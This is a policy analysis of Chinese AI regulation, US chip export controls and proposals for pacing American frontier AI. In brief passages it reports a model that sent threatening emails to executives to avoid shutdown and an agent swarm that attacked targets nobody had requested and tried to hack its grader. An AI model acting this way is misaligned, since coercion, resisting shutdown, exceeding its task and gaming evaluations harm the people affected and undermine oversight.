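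The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued the standard that supports these filings, and it took effect in November 2025. It mainly concerns services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. A developer has to do roughly the following:

1. **Check the training data.** The developer samples each source, such as a website or a dataset, before and after collecting from it. If more than 5 per cent of the content is illegal or "unhealthy", the developer can't use that source.
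2. **Test the answers.** The developer asks the model questions from a set of at least 2,000, which covers 31 kinds of risk. At least 90 per cent of the sampled answers must be free of all of them.
3. **Test the refusals.** The developer prepares at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. Those it should answer include questions about China's political system and history, so a model can't pass by avoiding every sensitive subject.
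4. **File with the regulator.** CAC teams carry out their own checks, with a strong focus on politically sensitive questions.
5. **Monitor the service.** The developer screens what users type, suspends those who repeatedly enter banned content, and repeats its own tests after important updates.

The 31 risks include subversion, separatism, harm to the national image, discrimination, copyright infringement and inaccurate medical information. None concerns an AI system that escapes human control. *Digital Rights Report July 2026* (Human Rights in China, 2026) cites research that found China's technical standards for generative AI increasingly include political requirements.

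The government's own review doesn't cover changes that developers make after release, according to *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (Hajdari, 2026). Developers are supposed to retest updated models themselves, but CSET's translators doubt that officials can enforce the standard's stricter parts when companies compete so fiercely and update their models so often.

### What the content rules cost

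The tests need almost no computing power. Answering all 3,000 questions takes 6 million tokens if each answer is 2,000 tokens long. Zhipu's trial of GLM-5.3-Flash on domestic chips processed about ten million times as many. Staffing, data filtering and waiting for officials are larger burdens.

Filtering could also make models less capable, because developers have to reject whole sources. If 6 per cent of a website's 100 million pages contained banned material, a developer would also lose the other 94 million. Chinese developers can't easily do without foreign text. The computer scientist Gao Wen has said that Chinese data makes up only 1.3 per cent of the world's large-model datasets (Fu, 2025, *PRC Elites Voice AI-Skepticism*). Losing the rejected sources probably affects a model's knowledge of politics and current affairs more than its maths or programming.

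The evidence on delays is indirect, because filing totals don't show how long each developer waited. Developers filed 64 generative AI services with the CAC in 2023 and 238 in 2024. Singer and Sheehan describe this as an accelerating rate, but the 2023 total covers only the four and a half months after the rules took effect on 15 August. The monthly average rose by around 40 per cent, from about 14 to about 20.

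Officials have also relaxed more burdensome rules. In April 2023 the CAC proposed requiring developers to ensure the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of all their training data and outputs, a standard no developer could have met. Scholars objected, companies such as Baidu lobbied quietly, and the final version in July was softer. At the time, the economy was weak, and China's leaders had recently seen from ChatGPT how far behind Chinese developers were.

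Singer and Sheehan see a cycle in which Chinese leaders loosen control when they feel technologically vulnerable and tighten it when they feel strong. Singer and Sheehan also suggest that officials may have come to see chatbots as less threatening than social media, because a forbidden answer reaches one user while a post can reach millions.

### The July 2026 rules on human-like AI

Social control also covers how people relate to machines. On 15 July 2026 five government agencies brought in rules for services that imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction, such as AI companions. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) sets out the main duties:

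- **Children:** Providers can't offer anyone under 18 a virtual partner or family member. They need a guardian's consent before offering other human-like services to children under 14.
- **Dependence:** Providers must remind users who show signs of addiction that they are talking to AI, and show them a notice after every two hours of continuous use.
- **Emergencies:** If a user appears suicidal, the provider must step in and promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact.
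- **Assessment:** Providers must send officials a safety assessment before launch, and another when they reach 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users.
- **Training data:** Providers generally need separate consent before they train a model on sensitive personal information from conversations.

App stores must check that a service has completed its assessment and filing before listing it. The largest fine is only 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), so the threat of suspension matters much more to a big company.

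These rules barely affect frontier development. They exclude work assistants, question-answering, education and scientific research, and Latham & Watkins thinks internal use and R&D probably fall outside them too. A company could lose some conversations as training data, but it could still train a stronger coding model.

### What scientists tell Chinese audiences

Several of China's best-known AI scientists have warned about losing control of AI. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* examines three of these scientists, using mostly Chinese-language speeches and articles from local platforms. Because they were mostly addressing a Chinese audience, their warnings are unlikely to be mainly a show for foreigners.

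Huang Tiejun, chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, signed the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause on models larger than GPT-4. By mid-2025 he preferred faster work on defences to slower progress, arguing that people should build stronger shields rather than blunt a spear because it is too sharp.

Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, wants safety and capability to advance at the same rate. He calls this the "AI-45° Law", after the angle of the line on a chart that plots one against the other. Taken literally, the law would require developers to slow down whenever safety research fell behind, but Zhou hasn't turned it into a rule for stopping a training run.

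Zhang Bo, a founder of AI research in China, said in 2022 that people had "already lost control" of neural networks while the machines were still rudimentary. He has since said that humans would lose control of machines more intelligent than themselves, and that such machines should be restricted. Zhang is also chief scientist of a company that sells AI security products, which gives him a commercial reason to stress the risks.

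Prominent figures have also given warnings. Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, has spoken of "existential risks" from large language models, citing one that sent threatening emails to company executives to avoid being shut down. Zheng Nanning, who briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, warned that summer about losing control of self-improving AI, according to Concordia AI's *World AI Conference Recap*.

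Logogram finds many of the proposed solutions vague. Huang's academy hasn't produced much safety research, despite his call to invest as much in managing risks as in development. Zhou's laboratory has done far more, including some of China's best tests for dangerous capabilities. But the training of its "safe by design" model, SafeWork-R1, doesn't obviously differ from that of an ordinary frontier model.

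### From warnings to binding duties

These concerns have reached the top of the government. In July 2026, Xi Jinping referred to "loss of control" in a speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* describes this as his first known use of the phrase specifically about AI, but cautions that he may not have meant what foreign safety researchers mean by it.

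Attention to the risk of losing control of AI has grown in China. By September 2026, the country's AI regulator had pointed to loss-of-control and biological risks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*. Less than a year earlier, a major state-affiliated think tank had ranked losing control of AGI as a medium-to-low priority because it considered the danger unlikely in the near term (Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*).

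The main official document on these risks is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which the CAC guides and the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, helps publish. Its first edition mentioned AI beyond human control, and a third edition appeared in September 2026. The second edition was not binding, but the Carnegie Endowment (2025) thought it could preview future technical standards and perhaps regulations. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the annual updates as a way for the CAC to keep its influence without rushing out new binding laws.

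Existing legal duties don't fill this gap. Rules from March 2026 require organisations to set up ethics committees and review AI work that poses ethical risks, with an expert review for some activities that affect people's behaviour, emotions or health. The rules could apply to research before launch, but they don't limit a model's general capability. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law promised better risk monitoring and safety oversight, but created no new obligations for developers (Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*).

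Testing is further along. In February 2026 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) added deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse to its safety benchmark, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. Companies can register for CAICT's assessments (ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*), but this is voluntary and much weaker than requiring them to pass a test before training. A new group that sets AI safety standards, chaired by Zhou, could eventually write stricter tests.

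Developers have acted mostly on their own initiative. Around the time of DeepSeek-R1's release, sixteen Chinese companies announced safety commitments similar to those that companies from several countries had made in Seoul in 2024. The Shanghai AI Laboratory is the clearest example of a Chinese developer that publishes frontier risk evaluations. Concordia AI, a safety organisation that runs independent tests, reported in May 2026 that frontier models' safeguards against misuse had improved, while their safety against loss of control had stagnated.

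Zhipu voluntarily delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights because of the cybersecurity risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The company says its GLM models have found more than 2,400 security flaws in software. The delay gave defenders more time, but Zhipu had already trained the model. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) describes Chinese developers as continuing to improve their models' hacking skills while some American companies slow their releases.

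### Doubts about the returns

Some Chinese economists doubt that AI will repay the money spent on it. Wu Xiaoying of Peking University compares AI's situation to the Solow paradox, the observation that companies had widely installed computers without a visible rise in national productivity. The Tencent Research Institute argues that much of the growth linked to AI has come from the investment itself rather than from more productive work.

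Mei Hong, a former president of the China Computer Federation, says promoters present isolated successes as general results. Sun Weimin, the CAC's chief engineer, said large models were still far from being real production tools. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, called the repeated development of foundation models a "tremendous waste of social resources" in 2023. He had an interest in saying so, because Baidu already had a model and would have benefited if others had built applications on it instead of competing.

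Fu describes scepticism about large language models as the prevailing consensus among Chinese experts, but this seems too strong. The survey behind the claim dates from March 2023, before China's first chatbots, and many experts may have changed their minds since.

Officials worry most about provinces copying one another. In July 2025 Xi complained that local governments always proposed the same projects, including AI and computing power, and asked whether every province should develop them. Tan Tieniu of the Chinese Academy of Sciences warned that duplication could leave overcapacity and "a tangle of bad debts". The party newspaper *People's Daily* urged local governments to build on their own strengths.

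They had reason to worry, because local governments had already built scattered data centres to meet official targets. Such sites are of little use for frontier training. On the earlier assumptions, 50,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DTs in one place could finish a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations in about 330 days. If the chips were split among ten provinces, with 5,000 in each and no way to link them, any one province would need about nine years for the same run.

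Caution about waste could help frontier developers if it moves scarce chips and money into fewer, larger projects, but it could hurt them if officials or investors lose interest in AI altogether. Venture capital investment in Chinese AI startups fell by almost half in the year to early 2025, partly because of the weak economy and worries about regulation. But DeepSeek completed a large funding round in 2026, so the strongest developers can attract money even when investors are wary of the rest.

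### Does caution slow frontier training?

The best argument that caution slows China's AI development is that some controls apply before a model is finished. Developers have to filter their data. Officials in Zhejiang reportedly screen DeepSeek's potential investors, and some of its employees have handed in their passports. The government has told leading AI researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, which makes it harder for them to learn from American colleagues. Officials also told headhunters to stop recruiting from DeepSeek, though this may help the company keep its best people.

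China's leaders have accepted serious economic damage for the sake of control before. During their crackdown on technology companies from 2020 to 2022, they imposed record fines and destroyed much of the private tutoring industry. If the cycle that Singer and Sheehan describe continues, better Chinese models could bring tighter rules. In *Trivium China Weekly Recap*, Schaefer sees a willingness to slow model releases as part of a long-term strategy, planned around the next decade, in which winning this year's race matters less than whose AI developing countries end up using.

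There is a stronger case that caution mainly governs what reaches the public. The launch rules apply to services and do not limit how much computing power a developer may use or how capable a model may become. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and MiniMax helped draft the 2025 standard, so its drafters knew what developers could manage. Chinese companies also tend to release their models soon after finishing them, which would be difficult if approval regularly took many months.

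Even a slow approval process would have a limited effect on training. If officials took two months to approve each model, every release would be two months late, but the delays wouldn't add up across generations because the developer could train the next model in the meantime. The developer would still lose two months of revenue and user feedback each time, which matters most to a startup with little money.

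Beijing's refusal to let most H200s into the mainland slows training far more than its content rules do. But the chip policy mainly protects domestic chipmakers, so officials would have the same reason to keep it if they thought AI posed no danger. Caution about AI would begin to slow frontier development if the government required developers to pass loss-of-control tests before a large training run or before using a model internally. CAICT and Zhou's group are developing tests that could make such a requirement practical, but no Chinese rule yet requires developers to pass them before training.

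## If export controls tighten

American export controls indirectly limit how large a model Chinese companies can train by restricting their access to chips. No Chinese safety rule sets such a limit. Washington restricted rented computing power in November 2026, and Congress was considering a further ban on chipmaking tools. The MATCH Act would stop the Dutch company ASML from selling or servicing chipmaking machines in China, putting up to $9 billion of its sales at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). Congress may add it to the annual defence bill, which almost always passes, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America’s new chip curbs on China are well-advised* (2026).

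Supporters of tighter controls expect Chinese models to fall further behind, while critics expect Chinese suppliers to grow stronger. Both could be right, because a company can lose its supply of foreign chips in a day, but Chinese factories would need years to replace it.

### The case that controls widen the gap

Anthropic set out the supporters' argument in its May 2026 paper:

1. Computing power is the most important input to frontier AI, and most past improvement came from using more of it.
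2. Chinese factories can't make enough advanced chips or high-bandwidth memory to keep up.
3. Chinese developers have stayed close by smuggling chips, renting them abroad and distilling American models.
4. If governments close these routes, Chinese developers will have less computing power and fewer American answers to learn from. Distillation itself takes computing power, so the first loss makes the second worse.
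5. The lead then feeds on itself. A company with more computing power can run more experiments and find better methods, and AI models increasingly help to build their successors.

Anthropic concludes that the United States and its allies might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. In one of its two scenarios for 2028, governments have closed the routes, and China does not match that year's American models until 2029 or 2030. In the other, Chinese models are only a few months behind and spread quickly through China's economy. In this scenario, Huawei and Alibaba also run data centres around the world on older chips, which China can spare because it uses American chips at home.

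In January 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that DeepSeek's success made controls more important. In September 2026 he again called for an end to sales of advanced chips to China, a crackdown on smuggling and measures against unauthorised distillation. He wanted democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible", according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*.

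Anthropic would gain commercially from these policies. Cheap Chinese models threaten to take customers from it and OpenAI, according to NDTV. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. This commercial interest is a reason to check Anthropic's argument but doesn't refute it. Anthropic has also given up some business. In September 2025 it stopped serving companies with majority owners in China, wherever those companies operate, according to *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* by its head of national security, Chhabra (2025). Critics have professional ties too. Graylin, for example, spent 35 years helping American multinationals build technology businesses in China.

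### How large the lead could become

Anthropic doesn't show how it arrived at 12 to 24 months, but a rough check is possible. The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026) reports a forecast the Institute for Progress made before the November rule. It expected nearly a third of China's advanced computing power to come from rented data centres abroad by the end of 2027, and another 7 per cent from smuggled chips. If China lost both sources entirely, it would have about 60 per cent of the computing power it would otherwise have had, and the American advantage would rise from 16 times to about 27 times.

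The following formula turns that ratio into months:

**Lag in months = 12 × s × ln(r) ÷ ln(4.2)**

Here r is the American advantage in computing power, s is the share of AI progress that comes from computing power, and 4.2 is the factor by which the computing power for frontier training runs grows each year. The table assumes that distillation stops completely.

| Share of progress from computing power | Lag at 16 times | Lag at 27 times |
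|---|---|---|
| One third | 8 months | 9 months |
| 56 per cent | 13 months | 15 months |
| 80 per cent | 19 months | 22 months |

The middle row, which uses the share implied by the Institute for Progress's estimate of the gap, supports the lower half of Anthropic's range. A 24-month lead would require computing power to account for nearly 90 per cent of progress, or AI models to contribute strongly to building their successors.

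Losing the foreign chips adds only one to four months to the gap in any row. Most of the increase from today's six or seven months comes from ending distillation, which chip controls can't do on their own. However, the calculation treats all Chinese computing power alike. Developers of frontier models rely more on rented chips than other companies do, so they could fall further behind than the calculated average.

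### The case that controls speed up substitution

Every Nvidia chip that a Chinese company can't get is a possible sale for Huawei or Cambricon. Such sales fund work on the next chip and bring feedback on the software. Graylin argues that controls have clearly accelerated domestic alternatives in this way, and that Washington loses leverage over China as the two countries' industries separate.

*A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay in the Cairo Review, argues that export controls also hurt foreign suppliers. Companies such as Nvidia, ASML and Applied Materials lose revenue that would have paid for research, and the essay predicts that the damage will last a decade. It also cites Huawei's efforts to rebuild China's chip supply chain. Its author has written with Graylin on the same subject, so the two aren't independent sources.

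Anthropic correctly replies that China's big chip programmes began years before the controls, but those programmes had achieved little in chipmaking tools. Local suppliers had less than a tenth of tool sales in China in 2021. By 2026 they had more than a quarter, according to estimates by the broker Bernstein in the Hindustan Times. The timing suggests that the controls led Chinese chipmakers to buy local tools they had previously avoided. Growing subsidies and several more years of practice probably helped too.

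Jin and colleagues provide weaker support. They found that Chinese copying of open-source projects rose most around announcements that directly restricted advanced chips. This is an association, and China had been promoting open source since at least 2015. The finding also concerns software, so it can't show that Chinese factories will replace foreign chips.

Part of the substitution argument fails in the short run because Huawei already can't make enough chips to meet demand. Extra demand lets it charge more but doesn't give it more memory or working dies. Extra customers do more to help it improve its software.

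Chhabra also rejects the idea that American chip sales would keep China dependent, saying that Beijing accepts foreign technology only until it can make its own. Beijing's own limits on H200 imports support his view. Because of those limits, an American ban on the H200 would do little more to help Huawei. Washington's November rule, however, has given Huawei customers that Beijing couldn't, because Beijing couldn't stop its companies from renting Nvidia chips in Malaysia.

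Controls on chips and tools also have different effects. An imported Nvidia chip provides computing power now and takes a sale from Huawei, whereas an imported lithography machine helps SMIC make more Huawei chips for years. A government that mainly wanted China to stay dependent would sell the chips and withhold the tools. Anthropic wants to withhold both because it prioritizes the lead in the next few years.

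### The first year of a cut-off

Chinese companies would lose rented computing power first. Models they have already trained would keep working, so test scores might barely change initially, but new models would be released late. Tencent has already predicted a delay for its next Hunyuan model, and Moonshot's major releases could take roughly twice as long.

Investors expected something similar. The day after Washington announced the rule, shares in MiniMax fell by as much as 6.5 per cent and Zhipu's by 6.8 per cent, while SMIC's rose by as much as 9 per cent, The Business Times reports. Chinese experts told the state newspaper Global Times that the rule wouldn't curb the country's steady AI development (*Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*), but Tencent itself has forecast a delay.

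Beijing could soften the effect of tighter controls by admitting the H200s waiting in Hong Kong. If it approved all 600,000 that it has held back, they would provide about two thirds as much computing power as Huawei's entire output for 2026. That would help developers through the first year, but officials would give up the protected market they wanted for domestic chipmakers.

### Two to four years

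The shortage would probably be worst in this period. Huawei would have used up its stockpile of foreign memory and would depend on weaker Chinese memory. The Nvidia chips already in China would be ageing while American developers installed newer ones.

**Chipmaking tools** would limit how quickly domestic production could make up the difference. SMIC makes Huawei's processors on deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines, the generation before extreme-ultraviolet machines. Industry insiders told the Hindustan Times that only about 40 per cent of the chips made this way work, compared with the usual 80 per cent, so a factory must process twice as many wafers for the same output. David Dai of Bernstein says Chinese chipmakers "are not able to shrink any more" with the tools they have. More DUV machines would therefore increase the number of chips they make without improving the chips much.

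Chinese factories prepared for a ban by buying early. China's share of ASML's equipment sales rose from about 15 per cent in 2022 to 40 per cent in 2024. By one estimate, the country now has at least 340 DUV machines, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023. A ban on new sales would take effect slowly because of this stockpile.

A ban on **spare parts and servicing** would act faster. If a lack of parts put a tenth of the working machines out of use each year, about 248 of 340 would still be running after three years. Factories could slow the decline by stripping some machines to repair others, but a single missing part can stop a production line.

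**Design software** is harder to assess. Huawei could keep using its Western programs while its licences last, but the suppliers would stop updating them for SMIC's new manufacturing processes. Huawei could probably finish chips it had already designed but would have more trouble with later ones.

The evidence for this period supports Anthropic's view. Even Graylin accepts that controls on chipmaking have had a near-term effect and that domestic alternatives are one to two generations behind. In Epoch AI's optimistic projection, Huawei's output roughly doubles every year until 2030, about as fast as Epoch expects Nvidia's to grow until 2028. China would then have far more chips than today but would not have caught up.

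### After Chinese tools mature

The critics' case gets stronger with time. Local toolmakers have gained at least three percentage points of the Chinese market a year since 2021. At that rate they would supply half of the market by about 2035, and the MATCH Act would probably speed up their gains. But they could reach that share by selling simpler machines, without producing an advanced lithography system.

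Ending ASML's servicing would hurt Chinese factories more than any other measure within a few years, but it might also teach them the most about lithography in the long run. A lithography specialist who writes as Lithos Graphein told the Hindustan Times that the machines would probably pass to Shanghai Aishengna, a Chinese company trying to enter the field. It could hire ASML's local staff, take the machines apart and study their data.

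Foreign toolmakers would also have less to spend on staying ahead. China accounted for 19 per cent of ASML's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 and a larger share at Applied Materials and Tokyo Electron.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* that whether a temporary lead is worth this drawback depends on when AI changes the balance of power. If AI becomes decisive in 2028, a lead that lasts until 2030 matters more than who makes better chips in 2036. If its main effects take a decade or longer, China's shortage will have come too early to matter, and China may have an independent chip industry by then.

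Ding expects the slower course. He studied more than ten technologies with many uses, such as electricity, and found that all spread slowly. Armies, for example, took decades to make full use of electric power. He also notes that in January 2025 Amodei forecast transformative AI for 2026 to 2027, and that Anthropic's paper now says 2028. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) replies in effect that AI has advanced drastically faster since the summer because it is helping to build the next generation of AI. Ding accepts that this could make AI different, but says companies would still need time to reorganise around it.

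Ding's history is good evidence about factories and armies but weaker evidence about software. After getting access to Claude Mythos Preview, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025, according to Anthropic. An attacker could use such a model just as quickly. A lead of one or two years could therefore matter a great deal in cybersecurity long before it changed the wider economy.

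### What China could withhold

China can respond with its own export controls, especially on rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets, missiles, drones and many electronic parts. In October 2025, after the United States extended its restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, China announced controls modelled closely on American ones. They required licences even for some goods made outside China if Chinese rare earths accounted for at least 0.1 per cent of their value, according to Mondaq's *PRC Announces New Export Controls On Rare Earth And Battery Materials* (2025). Chinese officials also planned closer checks on exports for advanced chips and for AI with possible military uses.

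Both governments shelved these measures under a trade truce that lasts until 10 January 2027. China has separately suspended its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States until 27 January. It produces 99 per cent of the world's primary low-purity gallium, a material for chips, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). Even with the ban suspended, exporters still need ordinary licences and can't supply the American military, Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund told Voice of America in *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026).

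Beijing can also choose narrower targets. In June 2026 it imposed export controls on ten American companies, including the rare earth producer MP Materials, in response to a Pentagon blacklist (Kok, 2026, *China moves against US rare earth, defence firms in 'calibrated' response*). Kyle Chan told NDTV that American AI also depends on many data centre components from China. Withholding those would slow American developers more directly than a rare earth ban.

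So far, China's minerals have mainly limited how far Washington will go. According to The Straits Times, Beijing's mineral controls helped make Washington back down in the 2025 trade war. Chim Lee of the Economist Intelligence Unit expects the MATCH Act to be "a pretty big red line" for China, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. Beijing responded mildly to the November rule. In Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*, Zhou Mi, a researcher at China's Commerce Ministry, said Beijing was being patient while Washington decided what it wanted, and that China's response would depend on the harm to Chinese companies.

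This leverage will shrink if China uses it too often, for the same reason American chip controls may lose their force. Each ban gives foreign buyers a reason to pay for other mines and refineries. President Trump claimed in November the United States would have all the rare earths it needs within ten months, according to NDTV Profit's *US Chip Curbs Force Xi To Weigh Response Before Trump Summit*. That seems very optimistic, since Western countries will have to recreate entire supply chains, according to The Cairo Review.

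### How to tell which side is right

The two sides expect different things, and outsiders can check some of them by the end of 2028.

| What to watch | If controls widen the gap | If substitution is working |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gap on private tests | 12 months or more | Still about 6 to 8 months |
| Training of leading Chinese models | Late releases, mostly on ageing Nvidia chips | Full training runs on Chinese chips, with outside confirmation |
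| Price of Nvidia servers in mainland China | Keeps rising | Falls while controls stay tight |
| Share of SMIC's advanced chips that work | Stays near 40 per cent | Moves towards 80 per cent |

The server price may be the most useful sign because neither government controls it. Its threefold rise in the year to October 2026 suggests that Chinese companies didn't yet see domestic chips as a good replacement. A falling price would be ambiguous if Beijing had just let in the H200s from Hong Kong.

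The capability gap between Chinese and American models is hard to interpret without first checking whether the controls are being enforced. If Chinese companies keep renting large numbers of Nvidia chips through licensed or hidden suppliers, a steady gap will not show what a real cut-off would do. A narrower gap would also be weak evidence that Chinese chips can replace Nvidia's if American developers had slowed down over the same period.

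## If American developers slow down alone

Export controls slow Chinese developers but not American ones. Alvin Graylin rejects the common view that China would take the lead if American developers slowed down instead. In CFR's *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, he sums up that view as "if we slow down, China won't, and they're going to win the race" and calls it "complete BS".

President Trump opposes a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins" (Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*). His former AI adviser David Sacks put the American lead at only six to nine months, so that "every month counts", 80,000 Hours reports. *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) sides with Trump. Some people who sympathise with a slowdown also worry about the US slowing down alone. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026), a guide for readers who would like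 slower progress, argues that one country can't make a slowdown work by itself.

### Amodei's rule

Much of the argument since September 2026 has been about *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI systems increasingly help build their successors, which he thinks has made progress drastically faster since the summer. The second is an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system grading them. He worries that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

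Amodei doesn't want to halt training. His plan has three steps:

1. Outside evaluators work inside each frontier company, with access like an employee's, and check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Some of this would need government support, because it is legally difficult for competitors to coordinate.
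3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic has committed to the evaluators, and Sam Altman says OpenAI will follow, according to The Times of Israel's *The problem with slowing down AI*. Evaluators make promises easier to check, but they alone don't slow a company down.

In a passage that Qian quotes, Amodei writes that if democracies slow down by more than their lead without an agreement, "(unpaced) CCP-associated projects", meaning those associated with the Chinese Communist Party, "will pull ahead". If American developers have a lead of 6.5 months and China never slows, they could stop for 6.5 months, work at half speed for 13 months or work at 80 per cent of full speed for 32 months before China caught up.

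Amodei says "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time well. Under his own rule, the present lead doesn't allow that much extra time, which is why he combines pacing with tighter chip controls and measures against distillation and model theft. Anthropic hopes such measures will produce a lead of 12 to 24 months, about what his plan needs.

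In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes the risks worse. But he points out that Anthropic is currently winning that race, and he doubts that the industry should regulate itself. A limit on every company would tend to protect the leader.

### What ChinaTalk expects

Amodei's rule treats China's speed as fixed. On 3 December 2026 ChinaTalk published an analysis of what would happen if China's speed depended partly on America's. It concludes that slowing down is more compatible with keeping the lead than many people think, so the United States could regulate without necessarily waiting for an agreement with China.

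If Chinese developers had no American progress to follow, their models would be an estimated 13 to 14 months behind, about twice as far as now. An American slowdown would give them less to follow. ChinaTalk applies this reasoning to two scenarios.

One way for American developers to slow down is to limit inputs such as computing power or AI-automated research. ChinaTalk expects this to erase a good part of the American lead but probably not all of it, because Chinese developers would have less new work to copy and would still be short of chips. Each further step in capability also takes several times as much computing power as the last, so a large cut in computing power would shorten the lead by less than one might expect. By the Institute for Progress's figures, halving American computing power would shorten it by about 3.25 months, a quarter of the 13-month lead that the chips alone should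 provide.

The other kind of slowdown is a release delay, in which development continues at full speed. Suppose Chinese developers gain six months of progress by following American ones. If American companies then hold back their models for an extra six months, Chinese developers lose roughly six months of new models to learn from. According to ChinaTalk, such delays would probably preserve the true gap, which includes unreleased models, and might widen it. Governments could combine the delays with limits on inputs.

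ChinaTalk says that nobody knows exactly what pacing would look like and that every version has drawbacks. It chose scenarios between what is politically possible and what might be effective. It also says that evidence on distillation is scarce and that other estimates of its value vary a fair amount. The benefit of following may also change over time, so an estimate from 2026 might not hold in 2028.

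Epoch AI's Anson Ho sees little reason why developers with few chips should find software improvements faster than developers with many, since those with more chips can run more experiments. ChinaTalk uses his argument to reject the objection that Chinese developers stay close to American ones through efficiency, which an American slowdown wouldn't affect.

A delay at Zhipu in the autumn gives some support to the idea that Chinese developers' speed depends on American models. Zhipu planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November but fell behind schedule. One person familiar with the matter blamed part of the delay on increasingly effective safeguards against distillation, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. The new chip rule could delay the model further, so its release date won't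 show how much each cause contributed.

The same report also contains evidence that Chinese developers can make progress on their own, though it relies on claims from companies with an interest in making them. Zhipu released GLM-5.4, which builds on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, and says a new design lets it match models three or four times as large. Moonshot denies that distillation explains Kimi K3's performance and credits changes to the model's architecture.

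### Ways to slow American development

The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, has published the most detailed designs for how the United States might pace its developers. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment and Avi Parrack of the research organisation Forethought have also worked on this question.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, set out four options for the AI Futures Project, after what they describe as the better part of a week's brainstorming:

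1. Pause the improvement of frontier models, for example by making companies use all their computing power to serve customers. They see this as a stopgap.
2. Set quotas, such as 70 per cent of computing power for customers and 25 per cent for safety research that companies must publish. Only 5 per cent would remain for making models more capable.
3. Let companies automate AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier.
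4. Have independent assessors estimate the risk from each company's work, and keep it below a limit such as a 1 per cent chance of existential catastrophe a month.

The publication rule discourages companies from passing off capability research as safety research, because they would pay for the work and then have to give the results to their competitors. The drawback is that Chinese competitors would get the results too. Lifland and colleagues would let auditors approve exceptions for sensitive code, and they are wary of making all American research public unless other countries do the same.

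Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, divides the possible rules into limits on inputs, safety standards that a company must meet before going further, and limits on how much progress a company may make in a given time. He would combine them in sequence. He likes limits on inputs because governments can measure them and companies can agree to them easily, but thinks companies could game them fairly easily. He is more hostile to a pause than Lifland and colleagues are, and considers it a blunder to stop and then resume from a worse position.

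*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes a scheme meant to make gaming harder. Each company would log every job on its chips, sort the jobs into those that make models more capable and those that don't, and publish the totals, which an independent auditor would check. In the paper's example, a company uses 64 per cent of its computing power for capability research and 19 per cent for customers. After reallocation, it uses 19 per cent for capability research and 51 per cent for customers.

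They estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. They don't think a year would be enough to make AI safe, and want governments to use the time to agree on a more durable arrangement.

The Institute for Progress is more hesitant. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues aren't certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh its drawbacks. They would first define when automated AI research becomes severely dangerous, and only then encourage companies to move resources into safety or into spreading existing AI. In the meantime, they want to extend the American lead to allow more time to manage the risks.

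The institute's own scaling figures suggest how much caps on capability research would reduce the American lead. The table below starts from Larsen and Dean's example and assumes that Chinese developers change nothing. It also assumes, as before, that distillation lets them close half of the lead that American developers get from computing power.

| Share of American computing power for capability research | Lead from computing power alone | Lead after distillation |
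|---|---|---|
| 64% (no cap) | 13 months | 6.5 months |
| 32% | 9.8 months | 4.9 months |
| 15% | 6.2 months | 3.1 months |
| 10% | 4.3 months | 2.1 months |

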